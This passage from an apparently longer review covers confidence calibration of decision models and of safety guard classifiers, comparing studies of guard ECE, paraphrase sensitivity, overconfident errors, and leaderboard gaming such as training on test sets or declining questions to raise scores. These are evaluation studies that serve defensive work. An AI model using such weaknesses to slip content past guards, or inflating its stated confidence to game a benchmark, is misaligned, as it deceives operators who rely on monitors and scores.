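| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | Lower: restricted access | 91.0% | 0.035 | He and colleagues |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | Lower: restricted access | 75.5% | 0.096 | He and colleagues |
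| TextWorld text adventures | Very low: newly generated games | 35.2% | 0.143 | Deußer and colleagues |
| FrozenLake, crossing slippery ice | Very low: randomly generated maps | 29.9% | 0.395 | Deußer and colleagues |

ECE is more closely related to accuracy than to familiarity. Calibration is poor on Emotion, an old public benchmark, but good on one of the two sets of restricted hospital records. ECE is high on the games, but they also require different skills, such as remembering which rooms the player has already searched.

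Jev's errors on FrozenLake may not be due to newness alone. A move on the ice can slip sideways, so the safest route often leads away from the goal. Jev headed towards the goal in all but 2 of 4,354 moves, with almost the same average confidence whether the move was right (0.70) or wrong (0.69). The problem largely disappeared when the description of each option included where the move could land. The maps were still just as new to Jev, but it no longer had to work out the consequences itself.

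In blackjack, where the visible cards are enough to determine the best move, Jev's confidence was informative even on randomly dealt hands. Jev chose the best move in 99.9% of the 3,167 decisions where its confidence was at least 0.9. When its confidence was below 0.6, it still chose the best move 73% of the time, so it was underconfident in those decisions.

Most of these results concern one model, TypeSafe's Jev, and TypeSafe released a new version, 1.14.0, on 14 October, after most of the tests. He and colleagues used the new version, but on tasks that the other studies did not include, so their results cannot show whether its calibration has changed. Deußer and colleagues have published their requests and all of Jev's answers, so anyone could repeat their test on a later version. But apart from the games, their inputs come from public datasets that TypeSafe could also train on. Jev's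 scores on those datasets may therefore improve from one version to the next even if it becomes no more reliable on a company's private messages.

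## Tests of safety classifiers on datasets they were not trained on

Guard models label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually to protect a chatbot or an AI agent. The software around a guard blocks messages the guard is confident are unsafe, lets through those it is confident are safe, and passes only the doubtful cases to a person. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain that when the guard's confidence is unreliable, harmful messages it confidently labels safe get through without review, while messages it labels correctly but with low confidence fill the reviewers' queue.

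Harmful messages are rare on most services, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as they nearly did on the forum where 1% of posts were abusive. Operators therefore run guards at very low false-alarm rates, where only the extreme end of the confidence scale matters. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless messages, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, because there were hardly any scores between zero and one where a threshold could be set.

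Operators also disagree about what is harmful. The policy for ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, covers four types of harm. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested it on benchmarks that define harm more broadly, and it missed half of the items labeled harmful. Many of these misses might be correct for a service that bans only those four types.

### Calibration in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. Several, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, gave most of their answers with confidence above 0.9. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 for prompts (WildGuard) and 0.114 for responses (MD-Judge).

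The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. Meta's original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.09 on prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.68 on those from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Its calibration also depended on which chatbot's responses it was classifying. On responses to adversarial prompts, its ECE was 0.105 when Llama 2 had written them and 0.494 when Solar had. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own Llama models. If so, switching to another chatbot may make the classifier's confidence less reliable even if users send the same messages.

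Temperature scaling helped little on datasets other than the one used to fit it. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard model on XSTest, a small set of prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. For Llama Guard, this cut the ECE on XSTest from 0.205 to 0.094, but the average ECE over the other six prompt datasets fell only from 0.298 to 0.291.

Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. It gives the guard a blank message, then divides the probability of each label on a real message by the probability that label got on the blank one. WildGuard gives a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. Any message with an unsafe probability above 0.5% is then labeled "unsafe". On HarmBench's prompts, which are all harmful, WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.063 to 0.001.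 On OpenAI's dataset, which also contains harmless prompts, it rose from 0.338 to 0.587.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the same guards on some of the same datasets. The table compares the two studies' ECEs.

| Dataset | WildGuard, 2024 | WildGuard, 2026 | Llama Guard 3, 2024 | Llama Guard 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.338 | 0.206 | 0.139 | 0.071 |
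| ToxicChat | 0.198 | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| XSTest | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.139 | 0.077 |
| BeaverTails | 0.232 | 0.127 | 0.323 | 0.266 |

The newer figures are all lower, often by about half, so ECE must depend partly on how each team ran the guards and computed the error. In both studies, though, WildGuard was worst calibrated on OpenAI Moderation and best on XSTest among these four datasets, and Llama Guard 3 was worst on BeaverTails.

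Hu compared four guards with six general language models on the same items from public benchmarks, about 200 from each, half of them harmful. The guards were better calibrated, with ECEs from 0.076 to 0.178 against an average of 0.205 for the general models. But a model with a low ECE could still miss many harmful items. OLMo-2-7B, one of the general models, had an ECE of 0.127 but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. If 99% of a service's messages were harmless, the model's overall ECE would be close to 0.063, and it would still miss 54% of the harmful messages.

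Rewording a response can change a guard's confidence that it is safe, even when the meaning stays the same. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos trained six open guards to score paraphrases alike, and this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 40%, even though calibration was not a goal of the training.

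New formats and policies can harm calibration more than new wording does. Pham and colleagues tested guards on records of AI agents' actions and on policies supplied with the input. Every public guard had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of the three benchmarks. The researchers then trained a version of Alibaba's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. Its average ECE on the three benchmarks fell by 35 points. Its ECE on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed, so the improvement would not have been visible in tests on those alone.

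### LLaDA-Guard and the overconfident error rate

Most guards read a text and predict one token, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues think this encourages overconfidence, because during training a guard can predict the right token from a few telltale words alone. When they revealed XSTest prompts to existing guards a tenth at a time, the predicted probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared.

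Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, scores the text instead of the verdict. It builds on LLaDA, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a message and measures how well it can predict them, once on the assumption that the message is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The difference is the score

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

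and the probability that the message is unsafe is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2, for example, gives 0.88. Since any word may be hidden, the model has to account for the whole message. By default it averages over three random choices of hidden words for each label, so it needs six calculations where an ordinary guard needs one.

The formula assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. If only 1% are unsafe, the base-rate correction turns 0.88 into 0.07.

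Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples from two collections, then tested it and twelve existing guards on seven other datasets. The table shows five of the thirteen guards. The F1 scores are averages over six datasets, because the seventh contains only harmless prompts.

| Guard | F1 | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.849 | 0.0875 | 0.019–0.160 | 0.33 |
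| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.781 | 0.0951 | 0.025–0.266 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.848 | 0.1091 | 0.021–0.238 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.758 | 0.1274 | 0.034–0.271 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.828 | 0.1384 | 0.032–0.269 | 0.48 |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the strongest classifiers, and Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. But the confidence of both was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's.

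ECE is a poor guide to the errors that matter most to an operator, which are those made with high confidence. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE (0.127 and 0.126), but Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times as high, which suggests that it made more errors with near-certain confidence. Lek and colleagues therefore also measured the overconfident error rate, the share of all examples that a guard misclassifies with a confidence above 0.9. If an operator reviews only messages below that threshold, nobody checks these errors. They published the rates only as points on a graph, where LLaDA-Guard has a low ECE and few overconfident errors, and Qwen3Guard is substantially higher on both.

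The rate of errors made with confidence above 0.9 is hard to interpret without the share of messages that get such a confidence. A rate of 3% of all messages could come from a guard that is this confident about 30% of messages and wrong on a tenth of those, or from one that is this confident about 90% and wrong on a thirtieth. The second guard leaves far fewer low-confidence messages to review. A guard whose confidence never exceeds 0.9 has a rate of zero but leaves every message to review.

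Lek and colleagues were assessing their own model, LLaDA-Guard, and its lead in calibration is narrow. It had the lowest ECE of the thirteen guards on only one of the seven datasets. Without BeaverTails, its average ECE would be 0.079, worse than Llama Guard 3's 0.067. LLaDA-Guard's lead in log loss is larger.

The tests also don't establish that scoring the text caused the improvement in calibration. To isolate that effect, Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the verdict token directly, and its F1 was lower on all five datasets they report. But they did not publish this version's calibration, and they had trained the model to reconstruct texts, which puts direct prediction at a disadvantage. It would be fairer to train two copies of LLaDA on the same examples, one for each method.

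### CorrectGuard and its three measures

Operators often can't check a guard on their own traffic, because privacy rules or contracts forbid staff to read it, and many commercial guards return a decision without a probability. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried to get around this by training a second model to read the message and the guard's decision and estimate the probability that the decision is right. They trained this model on 12 of 13 public datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

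The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, one of the three guards tested. Accuracy is how often the second model correctly judges whether the guard was right, and AUROC measures how well the second model ranks the guard's right decisions above its wrong ones.

| Second model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trust every decision) | 69.3% | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| Phi-4 | 76.2% | 0.781 | 0.206 |
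| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 0.739 | 0.230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 0.680 | 0.263 |

Phi-4's ECE of 0.206 was the lowest for any combination of second model and guard, but it is still a large error. GPT-5.4, a larger model given ten examples in its prompt, judged the decisions of all three guards more accurately on average. It returned only verdicts, so its calibration is unknown.

Llama-3.1-8B was slightly less accurate than trusting the guard every time, but it ranked the decisions fairly well. To see how this can happen, suppose a guard is right 70% of the time, and a second model gives every right decision a 0.9 probability of being right and every wrong one 0.6. Both probabilities are above 0.5, so the second model classifies every decision as right and is 70% accurate, the same as trusting the guard every time. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. But its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, and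 a threshold of 0.75 would catch every error.

The averages don't always cover the same datasets either. AUROC compares right decisions with wrong ones, so it is undefined when a guard gets every message in a dataset right. This can easily happen with datasets such as OpenOrca, whose prompts are all harmless, because a guard only has to let everything through. Faulkner and colleagues leave datasets with no wrong decisions out of the average AUROC but keep them in the average ECE, where each contributes the distance between the second model's mean probability and 1.

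The ranking was good enough to pick out safer decisions. Across the 13 pooled datasets, the guards were wrong 33 to 44% of the time. For each guard, the best second model could keep the 24 to 36% of decisions with the highest probabilities, and at most 10% of those were wrong. Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method for ranking and deferral but not for estimating a guard's accuracy in production. They also advise choosing thresholds by checking how well the ranking works in practice. An operator who can't label any traffic can only do this check on other data.

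### From public datasets to live traffic

Testing a classifier on whole datasets left out of training is much stricter than the common practice of testing it on a held-out random part of each dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two methods using classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal signals. With signals from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for separating malicious from harmless prompts was 0.996 on random held-out parts and 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four language models, the difference was 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the label right just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Another classifier identified the dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy.

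A dataset that one team holds out of training may still be in another classifier's training data, and developers don't always say what they trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of published prompts but only 33.8% of newly written ones, though the new prompts were also less explicit.

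Even without any such overlap, a different share of harmful messages can reverse a comparison. On Hu's balanced items, WildGuard was wrong 12% of the time and Llama Guard 3 20%. WildGuard missed fewer harmful items (11% against 35%) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (13% against 5%). Suppose these rates held for 10,000 live messages, of which 100 were harmful. WildGuard would raise about 1,300 false alarms and miss 11 harmful messages, while Llama Guard 3 would raise about 475 and miss 35. WildGuard would be the better choice only if missing a harmful message did at least 35 times as much harm as a false alarm.

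Held-out public datasets are useful for finding weaknesses, such as overconfidence on a new format, but an operator can't use them to predict calibration error on live traffic. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.160 over seven datasets. If live traffic were an eighth dataset from the same pool, its ECE would have a one in eight chance of being higher than on any of the seven. But live traffic also differs in its share of harmful messages, its formats and the operator's policy, so the real chance could be considerably higher.

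## Whether benchmark rankings pick the more reliable model

Suppose a buyer compares two decision models by their Decision Scores. Model A answers 97% of the benchmark's questions correctly and always outputs a confidence of 1.0. Model B answers 96% correctly and always outputs 0.96. A scores 97.0 and B scores 96.1, so the buyer picks A. Some of the buyer's inputs are unfamiliar to the models, and both get only 70% of those right. A still outputs 1.0 and scores 70.0 on them. B scores 74.4 if its confidence falls to 0.75, but only 71.1 if it stays at 0.96.

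If B's confidence stays the same on unfamiliar inputs, its 1.1-point gain comes entirely from thresholds between 0.96 and 1, where B defers and A doesn't. At any lower threshold, the software acts on every answer from either model. B's calibration on the benchmark therefore helps little unless its confidence responds to unfamiliar inputs. Its benchmark score doesn't show whether it does, because the score is 96.1 either way.

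The difference can matter a lot to a company. Suppose it receives 10,000 messages, a tenth of them unfamiliar, and a person reviews every answer with confidence below 0.9. A review takes 5 minutes, and correcting a mistake takes 50.

| Model | Mistakes let through | Reviews | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 1.0 | 570 | 0 | 475 |
| B, 0.75 on unfamiliar inputs | 360 | 1,000 | 383 |
| B, always 0.96 | 660 | 0 | 550 |

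Picking A takes the company 92 more hours than picking B if B's confidence responds to unfamiliar inputs, and 75 fewer if it doesn't. Even a Decision Score computed on the company's own messages would rank A first in both cases, because the score averages over all thresholds and the company uses only one.

But a buyer going by accuracy alone would also have picked A, which leads by 1 point on that measure. Scoring confidence, as the Decision Score does, narrows the lead to 0.9.

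### How a leaderboard could favour false certainty

Overconfidence lowers A's score by only 0.045 points because the benchmark is easy. Some benchmarks do become too easy, as WildGuardTest did. Artificial Analysis dropped it in the update that introduced the Decision Score, so it never counted towards a ranking by that score. JevBench has many hard decisions, 220 out of 534, and its calibration ratings are as far apart as 37 and 97, according to Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026). The formula implies that an easy test could rank an overconfident model first, but there seems to be no documented case of this on a leaderboard that scores confidence.

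Developers could also tune a model's confidence to a benchmark's own questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small "cheating" models, built from BART, T5 and GPT-2, that reached top rankings on the language-model benchmark HELM after training on its test sets, but generalised poorly. The researchers cheated on purpose, so the experiment shows that this is possible, but not how often developers do it. Among decision models, the closest cases are Snap 1.3, which gained points while declining more questions, and the two Baseten models that led AA-Symmetry by declining. Declining raised a score in each case, but the results don't show whether the developer intended that.

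Luck also matters when a buyer picks the highest of many scores. If A and B each answered 1,500 questions with independent luck, B would finish ahead about one time in twelve, even though A's expected score is higher. The winner's score becomes less trustworthy as more models are compared. If ten models all had a true score of 97, the best of them would score about 97.7 on average. In practice, the effect is smaller because the models answer the same questions and so share some of their luck. Close finishes are easy to find on current leaderboards, such as the one between the top three models in version 2 of the Decision Index. Only a repeat with new questions could show whether luck decided the order.

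This kind of luck inflates the winner's score without favouring overconfident models much. Scores vary only about 3% more for a model that states 1.0 than for an equally accurate one that states 0.97. A developer who cares only about first place might still gamble by having the model state 1.0. On a single question that both models have a 60% chance of getting right, a model that states 1.0 scores 100 or 0, while one that states 0.6 scores 92 or 32. The overconfident model has the lower average (60 against 68), but it wins 60% of the time. Over 100 such questions, if they are unrelated, it would need more than 80 right answers to win, which almost never happens. The gamble makes sense only if the answers to many questions tend to be right or wrong together.

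A benchmark can rank an overconfident model first if its answer key leaves out disagreement between labelers. If 70% of moderators would call each of 100 posts abusive but the key labels them all "abusive", a model that gives each post a 0.7 probability of being abusive has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30 on these posts, while one that gives 0.95 has an ECE of 0.05. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) reports simulations of this problem. In one setting, ECE put pairs of models in the right order 40% of the time, and it always ranked the overconfident model above the one that matched the true probabilities. A version of ECE that uses the probabilities as labels ordered the pairs correctly 90% of the time. The Brier score and log loss have the same weakness when the key records only the majority view.

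### Whether calibration rankings carry over

A buyer who picks the better calibrated of two models assumes it will also be better calibrated on other inputs. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a related assumption about network design. The study used a public collection of 39,234 image network designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, for a total of 117,702 networks.

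Among the 6,466 designs that differed in how their layers connect, the ranking by ECE on CIFAR-10 had little relation to the ranking on CIFAR-100, although both datasets contain the same kind of tiny photographs. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were negatively correlated. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which both have many categories, agreed better.

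The choice of measure made less difference, since ECE, log loss, the Brier score and most other measures ranked the networks similarly on any one dataset. *V-ECE* gives one reason a flawed measure can still rank models well. If ECE is too high by a similar amount for every model on a dataset, their order doesn't change. A leaderboard's calibration ranking may therefore depend more on its dataset than on its measure.

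Tao and colleagues used networks trained from scratch on each dataset, so their results don't show what happens when a finished model is given new inputs. Lehmann and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took 16 image encoders, trained a simple final layer for each on four collections of satellite and aerial images, and then left the models unchanged. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity.

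The table uses Kendall's τ to compare model rankings on clean images with rankings under the middle level of cloud. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Ranking on clean images | Ranking under cloud | τ | Pairs in the same order |
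|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.39 | 70% |
| Accuracy | ECE | 0.27 | 64% |
| ECE | ECE | 0.07 | 54% |

Choosing an encoder by its accuracy on clean inputs would have given slightly better calibration under cloud than choosing by its calibration on clean inputs. The figures are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the rankings on clean and degraded inputs also became less alike as noise and blur grew more severe. Under heavy sensor noise, even the accuracy ranking from clean inputs did not carry over.

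The ranking on clean images probably carried so little information because the encoders' calibration errors were so similar. On clean images, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.034, the general-purpose ones 0.038, and a baseline with random, untrained filters 0.039. Under the middle level of cloud, every encoder but one had an ECE above 0.2. The differences were large enough to be stable, and the ranking agreed well with the one under the heaviest cloud (τ = 0.72). The cloud ranking didn't hold for other kinds of damage, though. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated encoder under cloud but only average under motion blur.

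The amount of training data also affected the rankings. When Lehmann and colleagues trained the final layers on 1% of the data instead of 75%, the accuracy rankings still agreed well (τ = 0.75), but the calibration rankings did not (τ = 0.28). A published calibration ranking may therefore not hold for a company that adapts a model with a few hundred examples of its own.

None of the usual repairs fixed the poor calibration under cloud. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders under cloud at 0.40. Averaging five final layers improved calibration somewhat at the middle level of cloud but worsened it for one encoder at the highest level. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A leaderboard that measured calibration only on clean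 images would have ranked the Gaussian process last, even though it was the best of the repairs under heavy cloud.

On clean images, deferring the least confident tenth of the answers raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased, and became negative for a few encoders under sensor noise. These conditions were extreme. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under the middle level of cloud and 15% under the heaviest, where no company should be using the answers. The damage was also artificial, and the encoders themselves were not adapted to the task.

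Other tests in 2026 had similar results. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked methods of calibrating medical models that combine images and text, first on familiar data and then on data from other sources. Across 30 comparisons, the average τ between the two rankings was −0.06. Seventeen values were negative and 13 positive, about what chance would give, and none of the positive ones was statistically significant.

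Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether ECE could help a developer choose between versions of a network before the images change. They formed 26 groups of trained networks, picked one network from each group by a fixed measure, and checked how far its accuracy on damaged images fell below its training accuracy. On their scale, 0 is the best possible choice and 1 the worst. Choosing by ECE scored 0.206, choosing by accuracy on clean validation images 0.178, and choosing at random 0.394. ECE was more useful than random choice, but the uncertainty in the first two figures is too large to say whether ECE or accuracy is better. The test is limited as evidence about calibration because the researchers computed ECE on the training images and used it to predict a loss of accuracy, not a loss of calibration.

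### Calibration against error detection

A company that uses a model's confidence to find its mistakes needs the model to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Training for better calibration can weaken this separation. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested several popular methods on image networks, including label smoothing, mixup (which trains a network on blends of two images) and focal loss (which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies easily). For one network on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, and focal loss lowered it to 0.016. The table shows how well the same network's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

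| Training | AUROC | Average error on kept answers | Errors kept when 95% of right answers are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 1.0% | 45% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 1.5% | 41% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 2.5% | 45% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 1.1% | 46% |

The third column gives the average error over all possible thresholds, from keeping only the most confident answers to keeping everything. Mixup and label smoothing clearly worsened both this average and AUROC, while focal loss made almost no difference to either. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods often reduce overconfidence by lowering average confidence to match accuracy. If confidence falls on right answers as well as wrong ones, the confidence scores of the two groups can overlap more.

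The last column, however, shows that a company that sets its threshold low enough to keep 95% of the right answers would let through slightly fewer errors with mixup than with ordinary training. Mixup must therefore do most of its harm on CIFAR-10 at stricter thresholds, where a company accepts only the most confident answers.

AUROC can also mislead when two models make different mistakes. A less accurate model may have a higher AUROC because its additional mistakes are easy to spot. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, therefore recommend judging accuracy and ranking together by the average error on kept answers. In Zhu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, mixup slightly lowered AUROC for all four networks but lowered the average error on kept answers for three of them. A user who deferred doubtful cases would have been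 better off with mixup on those three.

Jaeger and colleagues treat calibration as a separate task. They object that proper scoring rules such as log loss combine calibration with ranking, but a user who wants to catch mistakes needs only ranking. The same objection applies to the Decision Score. A buyer can't tell from the total whether a model scored well because its probabilities are accurate on average or because they separate good answers from bad ones.

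In tests on six image collections, with damaged images, new subtypes and new categories, no specialised method beat the ordinary softmax confidence overall. But that confidence was sensitive to rounding. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers, because lower precision rounded more of the high confidences to exactly 1. Decision models may lose information in the same way, since Jev's interface rounds to two decimals. The Decision Score would barely change, because rounding a confidence of 0.998 up to 1.0 lowers the score on a question by at most 0.2 points, even though it can make a doubtful answer indistinguishable from a safe one.

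Later work suggests that calibration and error detection conflict less when testers look beyond the overall average. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined a model that detects 25 medical conditions. The worse its calibration was on patients who had a condition, the less it gained from answering only its most confident cases, and for some conditions it did worse than when it answered every case. Better calibration thus went with better error detection, though this is a correlation within one kind of task.

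*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) draws on a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues that helps explain both results. If another program can predict a model's mistakes better than the model's own confidence does, the model must be miscalibrated on some group of inputs, and the reverse also holds. The bank's classifier that assigned 0.95 confidence to every message was calibrated overall, but a program that could identify the Portuguese messages could have predicted many of its mistakes. Methods that correct calibration only on average leave the model miscalibrated on such groups. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group, also improves error detection.

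The conflict can also be avoided in training. Zhu and colleagues tried methods that favour "flat" solutions, in which small changes to a network's weights hardly affect its errors. Combining two such methods raised AUROC to 0.938 on the network in the table, and Zhu and colleagues also report good calibration with this combination.

### Training for correct answers

Leaderboards that count only right answers encourage developers to train for right answers, which can make a model overconfident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to give the correct label directly, while reinforcement learning had them reason in writing first and rewarded only right answers. The researchers trained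 each model on 500 examples of either general-knowledge questions or content moderation, then tested it on the same dataset and on a different one.

The table gives accuracy and ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | With calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (same collection) | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
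| OpenBookQA (different collection) | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation (same collection) | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest (different collection) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

Reinforcement learning usually gave higher accuracy, by about 3 points on average across all sizes. Supervised training gave lower ECE in all twelve comparisons, including the six on different collections, so the calibration ranking carried over to new data. These differences in ECE were mostly large and had a clear cause in the training, unlike the tiny differences between encoders on clean satellite images. The new collections also involved the same kind of task, which makes this a milder test than heavy cloud.

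Yaldiz and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the written reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the models answered each question 64 times, and the final word had a probability above 0.99 in 95 to nearly 100% of the answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the answers a model already produces, so there were almost no less confident answers for it to strengthen. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that supported another answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, still with a probability close to 1. The final probability evidently measured how clearly the reasoning led to an answer rather than how likely the answer was to be right.

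The proposed remedy, shown in the last column, treats the final word separately. Training raises the probability of a right answer, and after a wrong answer it moves the probabilities towards an even split between the options. This lowered ECE in all twelve comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning, by up to 9 points, but it also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by almost 3 points. The explanation may not apply to models such as Jev, which answer without writing out reasoning, and the experiments cover only one family of models.

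These results give a rough idea of how the Decision Score would affect a ranking by accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model was right 73.7% of the time after reinforcement learning and 68.6% after supervised training, a difference of 5.1 points. If each version's confidence were the same on every question, their Decision Scores would be about 74.2 and 73.2. But the supervised version's confidence varied more. If this helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it could well have had the higher Decision Score despite its lower accuracy.

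### The case for scoring confidence

Even an imperfect measure of calibration can be useful, because often no other is available. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that introduced models for satellite images, and none reported a measure of calibration. On JevBench, Jev and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both have an intelligence rating of 90, but their calibration ratings are 83 and 68. Two open systems tie at 80 for intelligence, with calibration ratings of 57 and 37. Without the calibration ratings, buyers would have no reason to trust one system's confidence more than the other's in either pair.

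The weaknesses of a confidence score also depend on the test. Models lose more points for false certainty when questions are difficult, private questions are harder to train on, and having many questions reduces the effect of luck. Variety matters most for unfamiliar inputs, because a test with only one kind of question can't reward a model for lowering its confidence on another kind.

Suppose 30% of the benchmark's questions came from domains unfamiliar to both invented models, the same share that the unofficial Jev Decision Index gives to new domains. B would beat A by 0.7 points on the Decision Score if its confidence fell to 0.75 on those questions, but would lose by 0.3 if its confidence stayed at 0.96. A would lead on accuracy by 0.7 points in both cases. The Decision Score would therefore favor B only if its confidence fell on the unfamiliar questions and those questions made up more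 than about 17% of the test.

However, the new questions would have to resemble the buyer's unfamiliar inputs. Swin-Tiny was well calibrated under cloud but not under motion blur, and in the controlled experiments with photographs, new subtypes caused more overconfidence than visible damage did. A model that gives lower confidence on garbled text may still give high confidence on a new kind of invoice.

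## What local labels, thresholds and monitoring can recover

A company can check a classifier on its own inputs, which no benchmark maker can do for it. Levin (2026) notes in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* that OpenAI, in its guide to the Decisions API, tells customers to set thresholds with "labeled examples from your application". With such labels, a company can measure how often the classifier is right at each level of confidence, correct the probabilities and choose a threshold. How much this helps depends on the number of labels and on how long the inputs stay the same.

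### Trials on users' own data

In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) tested six decision models on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. People had already labelled each log as passing or failing. Each model gave the probability that a log contained an error, such as a failed booking.

By default, these services flag a log when the probability is at least 0.50. Husain and Saha replaced this with the threshold that gave each model its best F1. Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash gained the most. To see why a default can fail, suppose a model gives every faulty log 0.40 and every good one 0.10. A threshold of 0.50 would catch none of the faulty logs, while 0.30 would catch them all. But only Perplexity Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's service had a threshold at which both precision and recall reached 80%.

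Moving the threshold doesn't change the probabilities. Husain and Saha treat calibration as a separate step that can make the probabilities more useful as estimates of confidence.

A hundred labelled logs are enough to show that a threshold is badly placed, but not to tell which of two similar models is better. If a model flags 40 of them and 32 of those contain an error, its precision is 80%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 91%.

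A much larger trial used police reports of road crashes in Texas. Officers describe each crash in their own words and often mention details the form has no field for, such as a driver's seizure. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, had Jev answer 27 questions about 195,857 of these descriptions, at about 15 cents per thousand, and compared a sample of its answers with 2,416 blinded human judgments. Jev's F1 was 0.908. One of two frontier language models scored 0.059 higher and the other scored about the same. Jev's original probabilities were not calibrated, but a correction fitted to the human judgments cut the calibration error from 0.0231 to 0.0069 on held-out judgments.

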